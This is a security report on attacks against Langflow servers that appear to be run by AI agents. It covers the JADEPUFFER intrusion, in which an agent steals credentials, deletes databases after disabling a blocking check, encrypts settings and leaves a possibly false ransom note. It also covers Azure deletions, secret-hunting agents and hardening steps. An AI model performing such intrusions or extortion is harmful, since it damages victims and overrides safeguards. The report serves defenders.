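The attacker entered and sent all its code through CVE-2025-3248, a flaw Langflow had fixed more than a year earlier. It first searched for keys to AI providers, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and database passwords. The cloud search covered Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several Chinese providers by name. The attacker then copied Langflow's own database, which contained saved credentials and user records, looked through the copy, and deleted it.

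The attacker then explored the internal network and tried default passwords on the services it found. The default password worked on one of them, a file store called MinIO. The attacker listed the store's contents and downloaded two files whose names suggested they held credentials, and one of the files contained an access key. It also scheduled a task on the Langflow server that contacted the attacker's machine every 30 minutes.

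The Langflow server was probably one of Sysdig's decoys, though Sysdig never says so. Sysdig mentions that a stolen file was saved inside a "jail" (a closed environment) and that the server showed the attacker planted text. Sysdig also watched the same server through a later attack, which few owners of a real server would allow. If the server was a decoy, the credentials on it were probably bait.

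The database server was a real machine on the internet. It ran MySQL, a common database program, and Nacos, which stores the settings that a company's other programs read. The attacker signed in to MySQL with the root password. Sysdig did not see the attacker find this password on the Langflow server and does not know where it came from.

The attacker worked from the Langflow server, but could have reached the database from any other computer on the internet. Nobody has shown that a key stolen from Langflow opened the database, so the case is weaker evidence about Langflow's secrets than it first appears.

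### The 31-second correction

The attacker tried several routes into Nacos at once, including a login bypass from 2021 and forging a login token with Nacos's default signing key, which has been public since 2020. The forgery failed because the owner had replaced the default key, and the attacker gave up on it. But the attacker had full control of the database behind Nacos, so it could add its own administrator account.

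The new account did not work at first, and a test login failed at 19:34:36. Nacos stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. The attacker's code had called a separate program to compute the hash, but that program probably returned nothing, so the account had no usable password.

Twelve seconds later, the attacker tried a default Nacos login and computed a hash for a simpler password. At 19:35:07, 31 seconds after the failure, it sent 15 lines of new code that computed the hash directly, deleted the broken account and created it again. The next login, 11 seconds later, succeeded.

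After that, the attacker spent about eight minutes testing whether it could break out of the database into the machine running it. It then encrypted all 1,342 settings stored in Nacos, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and an email contact. Finally, it deleted whole databases. When one deletion failed because other data depended on that database, the attacker switched off the check that had blocked it, tried again, and switched the check back on.

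Sysdig writes that the victim cannot recover the settings even by paying, because the code displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it. The attacker may still have a copy in its logs, since it reacted to the code's errors and so evidently received the output. But the victim cannot count on that, and no key would restore the databases that the attacker deleted without encrypting them.

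A comment in the code said the deleted data had already been copied to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this. The ransom note also said that customer data was encrypted, although the recorded encryption covered only the Nacos settings. A victim who trusted the note could have paid for data that no longer existed.

### Did an AI agent run the whole attack?

Sysdig first points to the attacker's code as evidence that the attacker was an AI agent. The attacker sent more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with plain-English comments explaining what each step was for. One comment identified the databases with the highest return on investment. Language models routinely write such comments, but people rarely do in code they will use only once.

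The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that no person was involved, because someone could have asked a chatbot for each piece and sent it by hand. The quick corrections make this less likely, because a person would have had to read the error, obtain a new program and send it within seconds, and keep up a similar pace through hundreds of steps.

An ordinary script can also react within seconds, but only to failures its author expected. This attacker's corrections fit several unrelated problems. When the file store returned data in a format the attacker had not requested, the next piece of code could read it. The attacker also made specific repairs for the failed account and the blocked deletion. Luck or a well-planned script could explain one such correction, but together they are hard to explain unless something was interpreting the errors.

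Sysdig also reports that, in sessions weeks apart, the attacker read text planted on the target and acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. Sysdig publishes neither the text nor the action, perhaps to avoid spoiling the trap, so other researchers cannot check this part of the argument.

Sysdig could not determine whether the model reproduced the Bitcoin address from its training data or the operator controls it. The address appears in Bitcoin's developer documentation as an example of an address format, but it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions. If the model reproduced it, the payment would have gone to a stranger, which would be an odd mistake for a human criminal to allow. If the operator controls it, the address is not evidence of whether the model acted autonomously.

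A person must still have set up the agent, given it access to a model, and supplied at least a general aim. The same person may have chosen the database server and provided its root password, whose origin is unknown. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions, which might have said only "make money from exposed servers" or might have named the victim and described each stage of the attack.

An AI agent very probably carried out the recorded steps and fixed its own mistakes without waiting for a person each time. Nobody has shown that it chose the victim or found the password that made the attack possible, so the evidence doesn't show that it ran the attack "end to end".

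Even if only this narrower version is true, more people can now carry out such an attack. As Sysdig points out, none of the techniques was new or sophisticated, and the Nacos weaknesses were about five years old. But combining them used to require someone who knew Langflow, MySQL and Nacos well enough to fix what went wrong, and an operator with an agent needs much less of that knowledge. Sysdig sells tools for detecting attacks and benefits if customers take this danger seriously, but it published enough detail on the corrections for readers to judge much of its argument for themselves.

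### Ransomware for AI model files

JADEPUFFER later attacked the same Langflow server again, this time with a ransomware program called ENCFORGE. In the first attack, it had encrypted data with a built-in MySQL function. ENCFORGE is a separate program written in Go, so it can work without a database. It looks for nearly 180 file types, according to The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026).

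Many of these file types are specific to AI work. They include model checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model), training datasets, and vector databases, which store documents in a numerical form that a language model can search by meaning. ENCFORGE also looks for some files from Apple computers, such as stored passwords and spreadsheets. Servers that run Langflow rarely use Apple's operating system, so ENCFORGE's author may also have had developers' laptops in mind, or may just have put together a long list.

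The loss would differ greatly between companies. The shop uses an outside provider's model, so its server would have no model to encrypt. It might lose the searchable copy of its help pages, which it could rebuild from the originals in a few hours. A company that had spent months training its own model could lose that work if the attacker could reach the only copy.

If the Langflow server was a decoy, this second attack shows what the attacker had prepared, but not that any company has lost a model to it.

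### Deleted resources in Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft connected JADEPUFFER to a destructive attack on a customer of Azure, its cloud service. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026), which uses Microsoft's name for the attacker, describes the attack as "agentic-driven". The attacker used two service principals, which are accounts that belong to programs instead of people. An orchestration server may use a service principal to read files or start machines in Azure, so an intruder on the server could find the account's credentials.

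The Hacker News reports that the attack lasted about 18 hours in early June 2026. For nearly 16 of those hours, the attacker used one account to list the victim's machines and services, making more than 300 requests. The attacker briefly used the second account for the same purpose, examining two subscriptions within five seconds. Late in the attack, the attacker also used the second account to list the settings of web applications, probably to look for passwords.

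The second account then made over 150 attempts in 35 minutes to delete resources or collect credentials. It made more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts within about seven minutes, and most of those storage accounts were lost. The attacker also targeted virtual machines, a store for keys and passwords, and the locks that protect resources from deletion.

All the attempts to delete SQL databases failed because the requests specified a version of Azure's interface that did not support them. This is hard to reconcile with the description of an agent that quickly repairs its errors. A simple script repeating one faulty request would fail the same way, and a script could also delete 100 storage accounts in seven minutes. The published timings therefore show that the attack was automated, but they do not by themselves show that a language model directed it.

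Microsoft calls the Azure attack an evolution of JADEPUFFER's methods. The attack took place before Sysdig's report came out but became public almost three months after it, so the order of publication does not show how the attacker developed. Unlike the database attack, this one did not require exploiting a flaw in Azure, because the attacker used two accounts that had permission to delete these resources.

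### Agents that search public code for secrets

In the autumn of 2026, researchers began to describe other attackers who used AI agents, often through ARTEX. This open-source program is made for penetration testing, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses. The user describes a goal in plain language, and an AI agent plans the steps, runs the tools and responds to the results.

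Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX to search public code on GitHub for secrets that applications use to sign in to Microsoft's cloud. The attackers' agents then used these secrets to enter the affected organisations' cloud accounts. Developers sometimes publish such secrets by accident, and a Langflow user could do the same by uploading an exported flow that still contains a key.

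*Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) adds that the sign-ins came from a single internet address and began on October 28. In one case the attackers copied data from storage accounts and Azure Key Vault, a service for storing keys and passwords. They also used the victim's AI services, as in the thefts of model access that Google investigated. The security company Todyl described attacks from the same address a day before Microsoft did.

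In one intrusion, the agent began taking data from Key Vault five minutes after it started searching GitHub, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026). Some requests failed because they specified the wrong version of Azure's interface, but about 28 seconds later the agent repeated them with the right version and succeeded. The same kind of error had stopped the database deletions in June.

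Dwayne McDaniel, who wrote Help Net Security's sponsored article, works for GitGuardian, a company that helps customers find leaked secrets. The article's timings come from Microsoft. McDaniel added a count of about 45 attack tools built around AI agents, including variants of the same program. Only four come with a scanner made for finding secrets. McDaniel writes that the others rely on general abilities, such as running commands and opening web pages, so blocking a few well-known scanners would not stop them.

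Five minutes leaves an owner almost no time to notice a leak and cancel the secret. Other intrusions with ARTEX were slower, but according to an FBI alert cited by McDaniel, some attackers still went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in less than three hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal seeking money who used a different set of agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours.

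### How much people still decide

People play a larger part in Microsoft's later account of ARTEX than in Sysdig's account of JADEPUFFER. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have misused the tool, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, and finds that they did so "to accelerate their existing workflows". Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for groups from China and "Sleet" for groups from North Korea. The six groups were breaking into networks long before they had ARTEX. They presumably still choose their own targets and use agents for laborious work such as mapping a network or trying passwords.

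Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) also describes people using the tool, although it calls these "machine-speed intrusions" a new paradigm. The two companies' descriptions are compatible with Sysdig's if agents can have different degrees of autonomy. A state group may direct an agent closely because it wants particular documents and must stay hidden. A criminal who will take money from anyone can leave more to the agent and accept its mistakes, such as a ransom note that may have given the wrong payment address.

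People expose AI attack tools to the internet just as they expose Langflow. Censys found 1,465 machines with copies of ARTEX that anyone on the internet could reach (Lake, *ARTEX*, 2026). Many of their owners may be testers with permission to attack the systems they examine. The total number of people who run ARTEX is uncertain because careful attackers would hide their copies.

In November, VulnCheck reported an attack on a Langflow decoy from an address that Microsoft had linked to these searches. The same operator may look for credentials both in public code and on exposed servers, which would make sense, since a stolen cloud credential works equally well from either source.

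A shared address is limited evidence that the same people were behind two attacks, because attackers rent machines, pass them on and route traffic through servers they have broken into. It also doesn't show whether an AI agent selected the Langflow server or a person ran an ordinary scanner from the same machine.

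## Hardening an orchestration server

A serious breach requires an attacker to reach the server, act on it, and find something of value there. Operators should start by limiting who can connect to the server, because strangers who cannot connect cannot exploit its flaws, including those nobody has discovered yet.

### Keeping strangers away from the server

The simplest measure is to keep the server on a private network. The operator uses a firewall to close Langflow's port to the internet, and staff connect from the office or through a VPN, an encrypted connection that makes a remote laptop part of the office network. Requests from outsiders never reach the server, so they can't exploit a flaw in any of its endpoints. This fails if an intruder already controls another machine on the network, or if an attack arrives through an employee's browser.

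If staff cannot use a VPN, the operator can put Langflow behind a proxy that requires the company's sign-in. An attacker can bypass the proxy if Langflow's own port is still open, so the firewall should accept connections to that port only from the proxy.

A proxy also affects Langflow's limit on password guessing. By default, Langflow allows five login attempts a minute from each IP address, according to its authentication guide. Behind a proxy, every visitor seems to come from the proxy's address, so one person's failed attempts can lock out everyone else. The operator can make Langflow read the visitor's real address from an HTTP header that the proxy adds. This is safe only if nobody can bypass the proxy, because an attacker who connects directly can put any address in that header.

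### Do public chatbots and webhooks need exposure?

An operator can keep a Langflow server private and still offer customers a chatbot and let a courier report a lost parcel by webhook, because neither the customers nor the courier has to connect to Langflow itself.

The online shop can run two servers. Its developers build and test flows in a private editor on the first. When the support flow is ready, they package it in a container image (a fixed copy of the program and its files) and run that image on the second server, which has no visual editor. The shop's web server relays customers' messages to the second server. Langflow's production guide describes the same division between an editor for development and a "headless" service for finished flows.

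The API still runs after the editor is removed, and in the set-up described in Langflow's guide to the production service, anyone with the API key can list the server's flows. The key gives administrator rights, because Langflow checks it against a value in the server's environment instead of linking it to a particular user. The firewall should therefore let only the web server connect, and the web server should relay requests to only one endpoint. The shop can also ban custom code on the second server, since nobody writes components there.

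The web server should pass only the text of the customer's message to Langflow. Langflow has a feature called tweaks that lets a caller change a component's settings for a single run, and by default it places few limits on which settings can be changed. If the web server forwarded the customer's whole request, the customer could use tweaks too. Operators can turn the feature off or limit it to fields they have declared.

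For the courier, the web server can provide a small endpoint that checks the courier's key, extracts the parcel number, and starts the flow. An attacker who steals the courier's key can then send only parcel numbers.

The objection is stronger for shareable Playground links and for flows that outside AI agents call through MCP, because those visitors use Langflow's own endpoints. The safest arrangement is a separate instance with only public flows and credentials whose loss would do the shop little harm. Langflow's guides are inconsistent about what a visitor's run can use. The authentication guide describes an anonymous run without the owner's credentials, while the page on custom components describes a run "as its owner". Until operators test this on their own version, they should assume that a visitor can use whatever the owner's flow can use.

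### Preventing an attacker from acting

Operators should run version 1.13.2 or later, which includes the fixes for the flaws IBM disclosed in October and December 2026. Attackers have exploited a new flaw within a day, so someone should be responsible for installing urgent updates the same day.

KIberblick's *Langflow: Lücken ohne Login, Update auf 1.13* (2026), an article on a German site for IT staff, recommends backing up the database, the secret key and the uploaded files before upgrading. An operator who has been using auto-login must also set a password on the existing administrator account, which owns the flows, or nobody will be able to sign in to it. Deleting that account or the database to get back in can lose the flows.

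If there is no fix yet, the operator can block the vulnerable endpoint at the proxy or turn off the feature that uses it. Sysdig recommended both for CVE-2026-33017, the flaw in public flows.

Several settings remove ways to act on the server. Operators should set them explicitly, because the defaults have changed between releases and an old configuration file can override a new default:

| Setting | Value on a shared server | What it does |
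|---|---|---|
| `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN` | `false` | Requires a password for the editor |
| `LANGFLOW_ENABLE_SIGNUP` | `false` | Lets only administrators create accounts |
| `LANGFLOW_CUSTOM_COMPONENT_ADMIN_ONLY` | `true` | Lets only administrators write component code |
| `LANGFLOW_BLOCK_CODE_INTERPRETER_COMPONENTS` | `true` | Blocks built-in components that run arbitrary code |
| `LANGFLOW_CORS_ORIGINS` | The shop's own addresses | Stops other websites from reading Langflow's responses |
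| `LANGFLOW_ACCESS_SECURE` and `LANGFLOW_REFRESH_SECURE` | `true` | Sends login cookies only over encrypted connections |
| `LANGFLOW_MCP_SERVER_ENABLED` | `false`, if nobody uses MCP | Turns off Langflow's MCP server |

The list of approved websites still matters in current versions because Langflow allows every site by default. An operator who hosts the editor and the server on different sites also has to loosen the login cookie's protection, and then depends on the list to prevent attacks like the browser-based login theft in CVE-2025-34291.

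Turning off unused features protects against flaws in them. The Agent-to-Agent flaw of August 2026, for example, affected only operators who had turned that feature on and published an agent without a login.

Langflow can also check its configuration at startup. In production mode, it will not start if the operator has not supplied a secret key or if it is set to store data in a local database file, and it warns about risky MCP settings. The published list of checks does not include auto-login or custom code, so a server can pass with auto-login giving any visitor administrator access.

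None of these settings stops every attack. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in custom component validation* describes flaws that let logged-in users bypass the limits on custom components. Operators therefore also need to restrict what an attacker's code can do once it runs.

### Containers and read-only files

A container should run Langflow under an ordinary account instead of root. An attacker's code then cannot change most system files and has more difficulty escaping to the host machine, but it can still read Langflow's secrets. One of Sysdig's decoys ran Langflow under an ordinary account, and the intruder could still list files and try to download more programs.

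The container must not have access to Docker's control channel, which can start, stop and inspect every container on the machine. The intruder on the Kestra server used it to read other containers' settings and could probably have taken over the whole machine with it. Some operators have a reason to allow this access, because Langflow can run tools for AI agents through Docker. They can turn on a setting that rejects the most dangerous options, such as giving a tool access to the machine's own folders, but running those tools on a separate machine is safer.

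A read-only file system, the default in Langflow's production package for Kubernetes, prevents changes to the program. It would probably have stopped the intruder who edited RAGFlow's startup files to copy each new model key. It would also make the file upload flaw CVE-2026-5027 much harder to turn into code execution, because the attacker could not replace Langflow's Python files.

Langflow still needs writable folders for uploads, caches and temporary files, and an intruder can use them too. Microsoft (2026) recommends preventing programs from starting in temporary folders, where the LiteLLM intruder had placed one. This does not stop Python code that an attacker sends directly to a running Python process, because that code never has to be saved as a file.

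Langflow's sandbox adds little here because it does not cover custom components, although Holm Security gives the sandbox as a reason to run version 1.12.0 or later. It is off by default. If an operator turns it on and the machine cannot run it, Langflow returns an error instead of running the code unprotected.

### Making stolen access worth less

Each flow should have its own credentials, limited to what that flow needs to do. For the support flow, the shop's database administrator can create a view (a virtual table) that shows only order numbers and delivery dates, and an account that can read only that view. An intruder who steals the account's credentials can't use them to look up customers' names. If someone misuses the account, the administrator can tell from the database's logs which flow it belongs to.

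Separate credentials help only if the flows also run in separate Langflow processes. Langflow's developers advise companies that host it for several customers to give each customer a separate process, storage, network and database. The shop can do the same for its departments. The personnel department's flow should get its own instance, since employees' sick leave is more sensitive than delivery dates. A smaller company may reasonably run several low-risk flows in one instance.

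A spending cap limits how much a thief can spend with a stolen model key. The provider or gateway has to refuse requests once the cap is reached, because an email alert may go unread overnight. Microsoft recommends giving each team its own key with a limit instead of sharing a master key. A cap also lets an attacker stop the shop's chatbot by using up the allowance, but that costs less than an unlimited bill.

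Short-lived credentials reduce how long a thief can use them after losing access to the server, as the shop's example showed.

### Limiting outgoing connections

A server that runs one support flow needs to contact only a few other machines. The operator can block all outgoing connections except those to the model provider, Slack and the order database. An intruder's code then can't download a miner from an unknown address or connect to a control server. The filter has to be outside Langflow, in the firewall or a proxy for outgoing traffic, because Langflow's own checks cover only certain components. According to its guide, some database programs can also connect to further machines after the check.

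The LiteLLM intruder tried three programs for sending out stolen data, in case one was missing or blocked. Blocking only one program would have failed, but a filter that allowed connections only to approved destinations could have stopped all three. Microsoft also recommends blocking connections to raw IP addresses, which attackers often use.

Data can still leave through permitted routes. An intruder could post it to Slack or return it in the server's reply to the attack request, as attackers could with CVE-2025-3248, the flaw in the code checker. The Kestra intruder saved collected data in Kestra's storage, from which they could presumably fetch it through the normal interface. Limits on outgoing traffic make remote control and mining harder, but operators should not rely on them to keep secrets from leaving.

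They also restrict what developers can build. An agent that reads arbitrary web pages needs broad internet access, so it should run on a different server from an agent that can query customer records.

### What a secrets vault adds

A secrets vault is a separate service that stores credentials and gives each one only to approved programs. When the Langflow server needs the database password, for example to answer a customer's question about a parcel, it proves its identity to the vault and requests the password. The vault records the request. The operator can replace the password in one place, and some vaults can create a temporary database account for each program.

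Keeping passwords in a vault protects them from someone who steals Langflow's database or a backup. The vault's log also shows which credentials an intruder requested, so the shop can cancel those first. Microsoft recommends a managed secret store over environment variables, which the LiteLLM intruder could read all at once.

A vault gives the password to any code running in Langflow's process, including an attacker's, because all of that code has the server's identity. A vault also would not have stopped the RAGFlow intruder, who captured new keys as users typed them in.

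Langflow's Kubernetes guide recommends keeping API keys in Kubernetes Secrets, but its example then passes a key to Langflow as an environment variable. With this setup, someone who steals the configuration file doesn't get the key, but code running on the server can still read it.

The shop can keep the provider's key off the Langflow server by sending model requests through a gateway. Langflow then holds only a limited key for the gateway. An intruder could call the model with that key until someone cancelled it, but could not take the provider's key without also breaking into the gateway. The gateway then needs at least as much protection as Langflow, as the attack on LiteLLM showed.

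### Noticing an intruder

Operators should send logs from Langflow, the proxy and the operating system to another machine immediately. The intruder on VulnCheck's decoy switched off the service that recorded security activity. Copies on a separate machine would have preserved everything logged before then, and an alert could have been triggered when the logs stopped arriving. The Langflow server should be able to add to the remote logs but not delete them.

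The most useful alerts cover behaviour that a flow rarely needs. Langflow normally calls models and databases, so starting a command shell or a download program is suspicious. Sysdig, which sells software for this, points out that such rules can detect an attack through an unknown flaw, because they are triggered by what the intruder does next. Microsoft recommends alerts on scheduled tasks, new SSH keys and programs that start from temporary folders.

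Some flows legitimately run commands, so the operator first has to learn what is normal. An alert on new processes would also miss code that runs inside Langflow and uses Python alone to read environment variables and send them out, so unusual outgoing connections are worth watching separately. The RAGFlow server contacted an address supplied by the attacker several days before the attacker ran any code, so an alert on that connection could have given the owner time to act.

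Langflow records when someone last used each API key, which can reveal a stolen one. However, its production guide tells operators to turn this tracking off, and an intruder with access to the database could alter the record. The proxy's log is a better record of who connected.

A fake cloud key is another easy way to detect a break-in. The operator leaves the key in the server's configuration file, unused by any real program, and sets an alert for any attempt to sign in with it. The thief on hrbrmstr's honeypots tried each stolen key within ten seconds, so the alert could come quickly.

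### Which measures would have stopped which attacks

In the table, "prevents" means the measure stops a stranger on the internet who has no account. "Limits" means the attack may still succeed, but the measure makes it harder or less damaging.

| Measure | CVE-2025-3248 (code checker) | CVE-2026-33017 (public flow) | CVE-2025-34291 (browser login) | CVE-2026-5027 (file upload) | CVE-2026-33497 (signing key) |
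|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private network, with the web server relaying only chat messages | Prevents: strangers cannot reach the checker | Prevents: strangers cannot reach the public endpoint | No effect: an employee's browser makes the request | Prevents: strangers cannot upload | Prevents: strangers cannot request pictures |
| Authenticating proxy for every endpoint | Prevents: visitors must sign in first | Prevents: visitors must sign in, unless the operator exempts public flows | Limits: the browser may send the proxy's cookie too | Prevents: visitors must sign in first | Prevents: visitors must sign in first |
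| Upgrade to a fixed version | Prevents: the checker requires a login | Prevents: the server builds only stored flows | Prevents: other sites cannot use the login cookie | Prevents: uploads stay in their folder | Prevents: the server rejects outside paths |
| Auto-login off | No effect: the checker required no login | Limits: the attacker needs an existing public flow | No effect: the attacker steals a real login | Prevents: uploading requires an account | No effect: pictures load before login |
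| No public flows, with auto-login off | No effect: the checker does not need a flow | Prevents: the attacker has no public flow to name | No effect: the attacker uses a login | No effect: the attacker uses an upload | No effect: the attacker requests a picture |
| List of approved websites | No effect: the attacker needs no browser | No effect: the attacker needs no browser | Prevents: other sites cannot read the new tokens | No effect: the attacker needs no browser | No effect: the attacker needs no browser |
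| Ordinary account in a container | Limits: the code has fewer permissions | Limits: the code has fewer permissions | Limits: the code has fewer permissions | Limits: the attacker can overwrite fewer files | No effect: Langflow must be able to read its key |
| Read-only file system | Limits: the code cannot alter the program | Limits: the code cannot alter the program | Limits: the code cannot alter the program | Limits: only some folders accept files | No effect: the attacker only reads |
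| Narrow credentials and spending caps | Limits: stolen keys open less | Limits: stolen keys open less | Limits: stolen keys open less | Limits: stolen keys open less | Limits: a forged login reaches less |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Limits: blocks downloads, but replies can carry secrets | Limits: blocks the transfers Sysdig recorded | Limits: blocks downloads, but the browser gets replies | Limits: blocks most remote control | No effect: the key is in the reply |
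| Logs and alerts on another machine | Limits: a new process can raise an alarm | Limits: a new process can raise an alarm | Limits: the login looks normal, but later steps may not | Limits: a changed file can raise an alarm | Limits: the proxy's log shows the request |

Upgrading is the only single measure that prevents all five attacks, but it works only after the developers release a fix and the operator installs it. A private network combined with a list of approved websites would also have prevented all five, even if the operator knew about none of the flaws. The list has been available since version 1.6.0.

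Turning off auto-login by itself would have prevented only one of these attacks, but it is essential against CVE-2026-9198 and similar attacks that begin by requesting a session without logging in.

### After a suspected break-in

Holm Security and KIberblick both advise owners of exposed, vulnerable servers to assume that someone has copied the keys. An intruder can take them in seconds and leave no program behind, so an operator does not need proof of theft before responding.

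The operator should isolate the server by blocking every connection except the investigator's. The machine is better left running, because switching it off erases its memory, which may contain the only copy of a program that has deleted its own file. Isolation does not stop an attacker from using stolen keys elsewhere, so the operator should revoke cloud credentials and model keys at the same time, even if this stops the chatbot.

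Next, the operator preserves evidence by copying the memory and disk, then saving logs from the proxy, database, model provider and cloud account before those services delete them. The copies should go somewhere the server's credentials can't access. In the attack on the Microsoft cloud customer, the intruder had permission to delete storage and could have deleted any evidence kept there.

The operator can then build a new server from a clean image of the latest version, which is safer than cleaning the old one because intruders often leave several ways to return. Reusing the old storage is also risky. The intruder on VulnCheck's decoy left a program in its storage that would have survived a new container, and the old database may contain accounts, API keys or component code that the attacker added. It is safest to restore the flows from a copy made before the break-in and compare each agent's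 instructions with that copy.

The new server needs new secrets, and it should be running the fixed version before it gets any of them. If the operator changes the signing key on a server that still has CVE-2026-33497, the attacker can read the new key the same way. As well as the provider keys, the replacements must include:

- the database and administrator passwords
- Langflow's API keys
- cloud credentials and SSH keys
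- tokens for services such as Slack
- Langflow's secret key

Replacing only the secret key would stop forged logins, but a stolen database password would still work. IBM's *Weak Cryptographic Key Derivation Exposed All Stored Credentials* (2026) warns that in versions up to 1.10.0, anyone with the key could decrypt every credential in a copied database.

Langflow has a script for changing the secret key. According to Langflow's description, it decrypts the stored credentials with the old key, encrypts them again with a new one, and ends existing sessions. This is enough for a routine change, but after a theft the operator also has to replace the credentials themselves. The script keeps a backup of the old key, which the operator should move off the server.

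Some installations sign logins with a separate key pair instead of the secret key. Langflow stores any pair it generates in the configuration folder, where an intruder could have copied it. Changing the secret key does not replace the pair, so the operator has to replace both.

Finally, the operator should check every system the server could reach. The database's logs may show large exports, and the model provider's usage page may show requests at odd hours. In the cloud account, the operator should look for new keys and machines, and for changes to existing functions, such as the one altered in the intrusion Sysdig investigated. The operator should also look for new users, because an intruder who has created an account there no longer needs the stolen credential.

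### Why an upgrade is not enough

Upgrading Langflow replaces its own files but does not remove a scheduled task, remote-control program or SSH key that an attacker left elsewhere on the machine. It also does not revoke a stolen model key, which the provider may still accept.

After an upgrade to 1.13.2, users have to sign in again, but access tokens issued before the upgrade, including year-long tokens from auto-login, still work until they expire or the operator changes the signing key.

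Public alerts often don't tell operators to search for earlier break-ins. CSA Singapore's warning about CVE-2025-34291 advises only an immediate update, even though attackers were already using the flaw. CISA's newer directive also requires that search when the flaw is among the most dangerous.

### Priorities for a small team

The steps below are in order of priority because a team of two or three people cannot do them all at once. Langflow's guides support most of them, and government alerts recommend updating promptly. ThaiCERT's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Langflow AI Development Platform Actively Exploited; Immediate Updates Recommended* (2026) puts updating first, as does CSA Singapore. Here, closing the port comes before updating because it takes minutes, needs no preparation, and also protects against flaws that have no fix.

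1. Close Langflow's port to the internet today. If customers use a chatbot, let only the web server connect.
2. If strangers could reach a vulnerable version or an open login, follow the steps for a suspected break-in. Cancel the cloud and model keys first.
3. Back up the server, set an administrator's password, and upgrade to version 1.13.2 or later.
4. Turn off auto-login and registration, list the approved websites, let only administrators write components, and disable features nobody uses.
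5. Put a spending cap on the model key, and give each flow a database account that can read only what it needs.
6. Move public flows to a separate server without the editor, and keep the editor on the private network.
7. Run Langflow in a container under an ordinary account, with read-only program files, no access to Docker's controls, and a short list of permitted outgoing connections.
8. Send logs to another machine, and set alerts for command shells and unfamiliar connections.
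9. Name one person who receives Langflow's security notices and can take the server offline without asking anyone, and delete trial servers that no longer have an owner.
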